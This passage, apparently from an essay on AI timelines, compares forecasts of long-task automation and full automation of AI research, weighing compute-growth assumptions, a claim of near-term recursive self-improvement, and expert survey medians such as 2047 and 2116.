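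For one-month tasks, the assumption about compute accounts for four of the six years between the earliest and latest dates. It matters less if models are already as capable as METR's tasks suggest, because they would reach one-month tasks before or around the time OpenAI's compute growth slows. Even then, it matters for longer tasks. A time horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every 196 days would reach one year in early 2030. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028 and horizon growth halved with it, the date would be early 2032.

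Forecasts of full automation of AI research differ much more, mainly because of the dispute over software feedback. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's finding at Anthropic puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, possibly less than a year away. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, automating the researchers would not speed up progress at all.

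Compute explains little of the gap between these forecasts and surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues contrast the 2030s dates from compute-based models with a survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The previous year's survey gave 2060. In the newer survey, the median for full automation of labour was 2116, and rewording the same question moved answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with the same information and the same definition of human-level AI still reach very different conclusions.
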